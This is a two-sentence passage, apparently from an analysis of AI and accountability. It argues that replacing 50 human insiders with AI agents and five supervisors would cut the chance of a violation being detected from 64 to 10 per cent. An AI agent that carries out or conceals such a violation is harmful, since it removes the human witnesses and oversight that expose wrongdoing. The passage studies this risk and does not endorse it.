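Automation would also reduce the number of people who know about a violation. Replacing the 50 insiders in the earlier example with AI agents and five human supervisors would cut the detection probability from 64 to 10 per cent.
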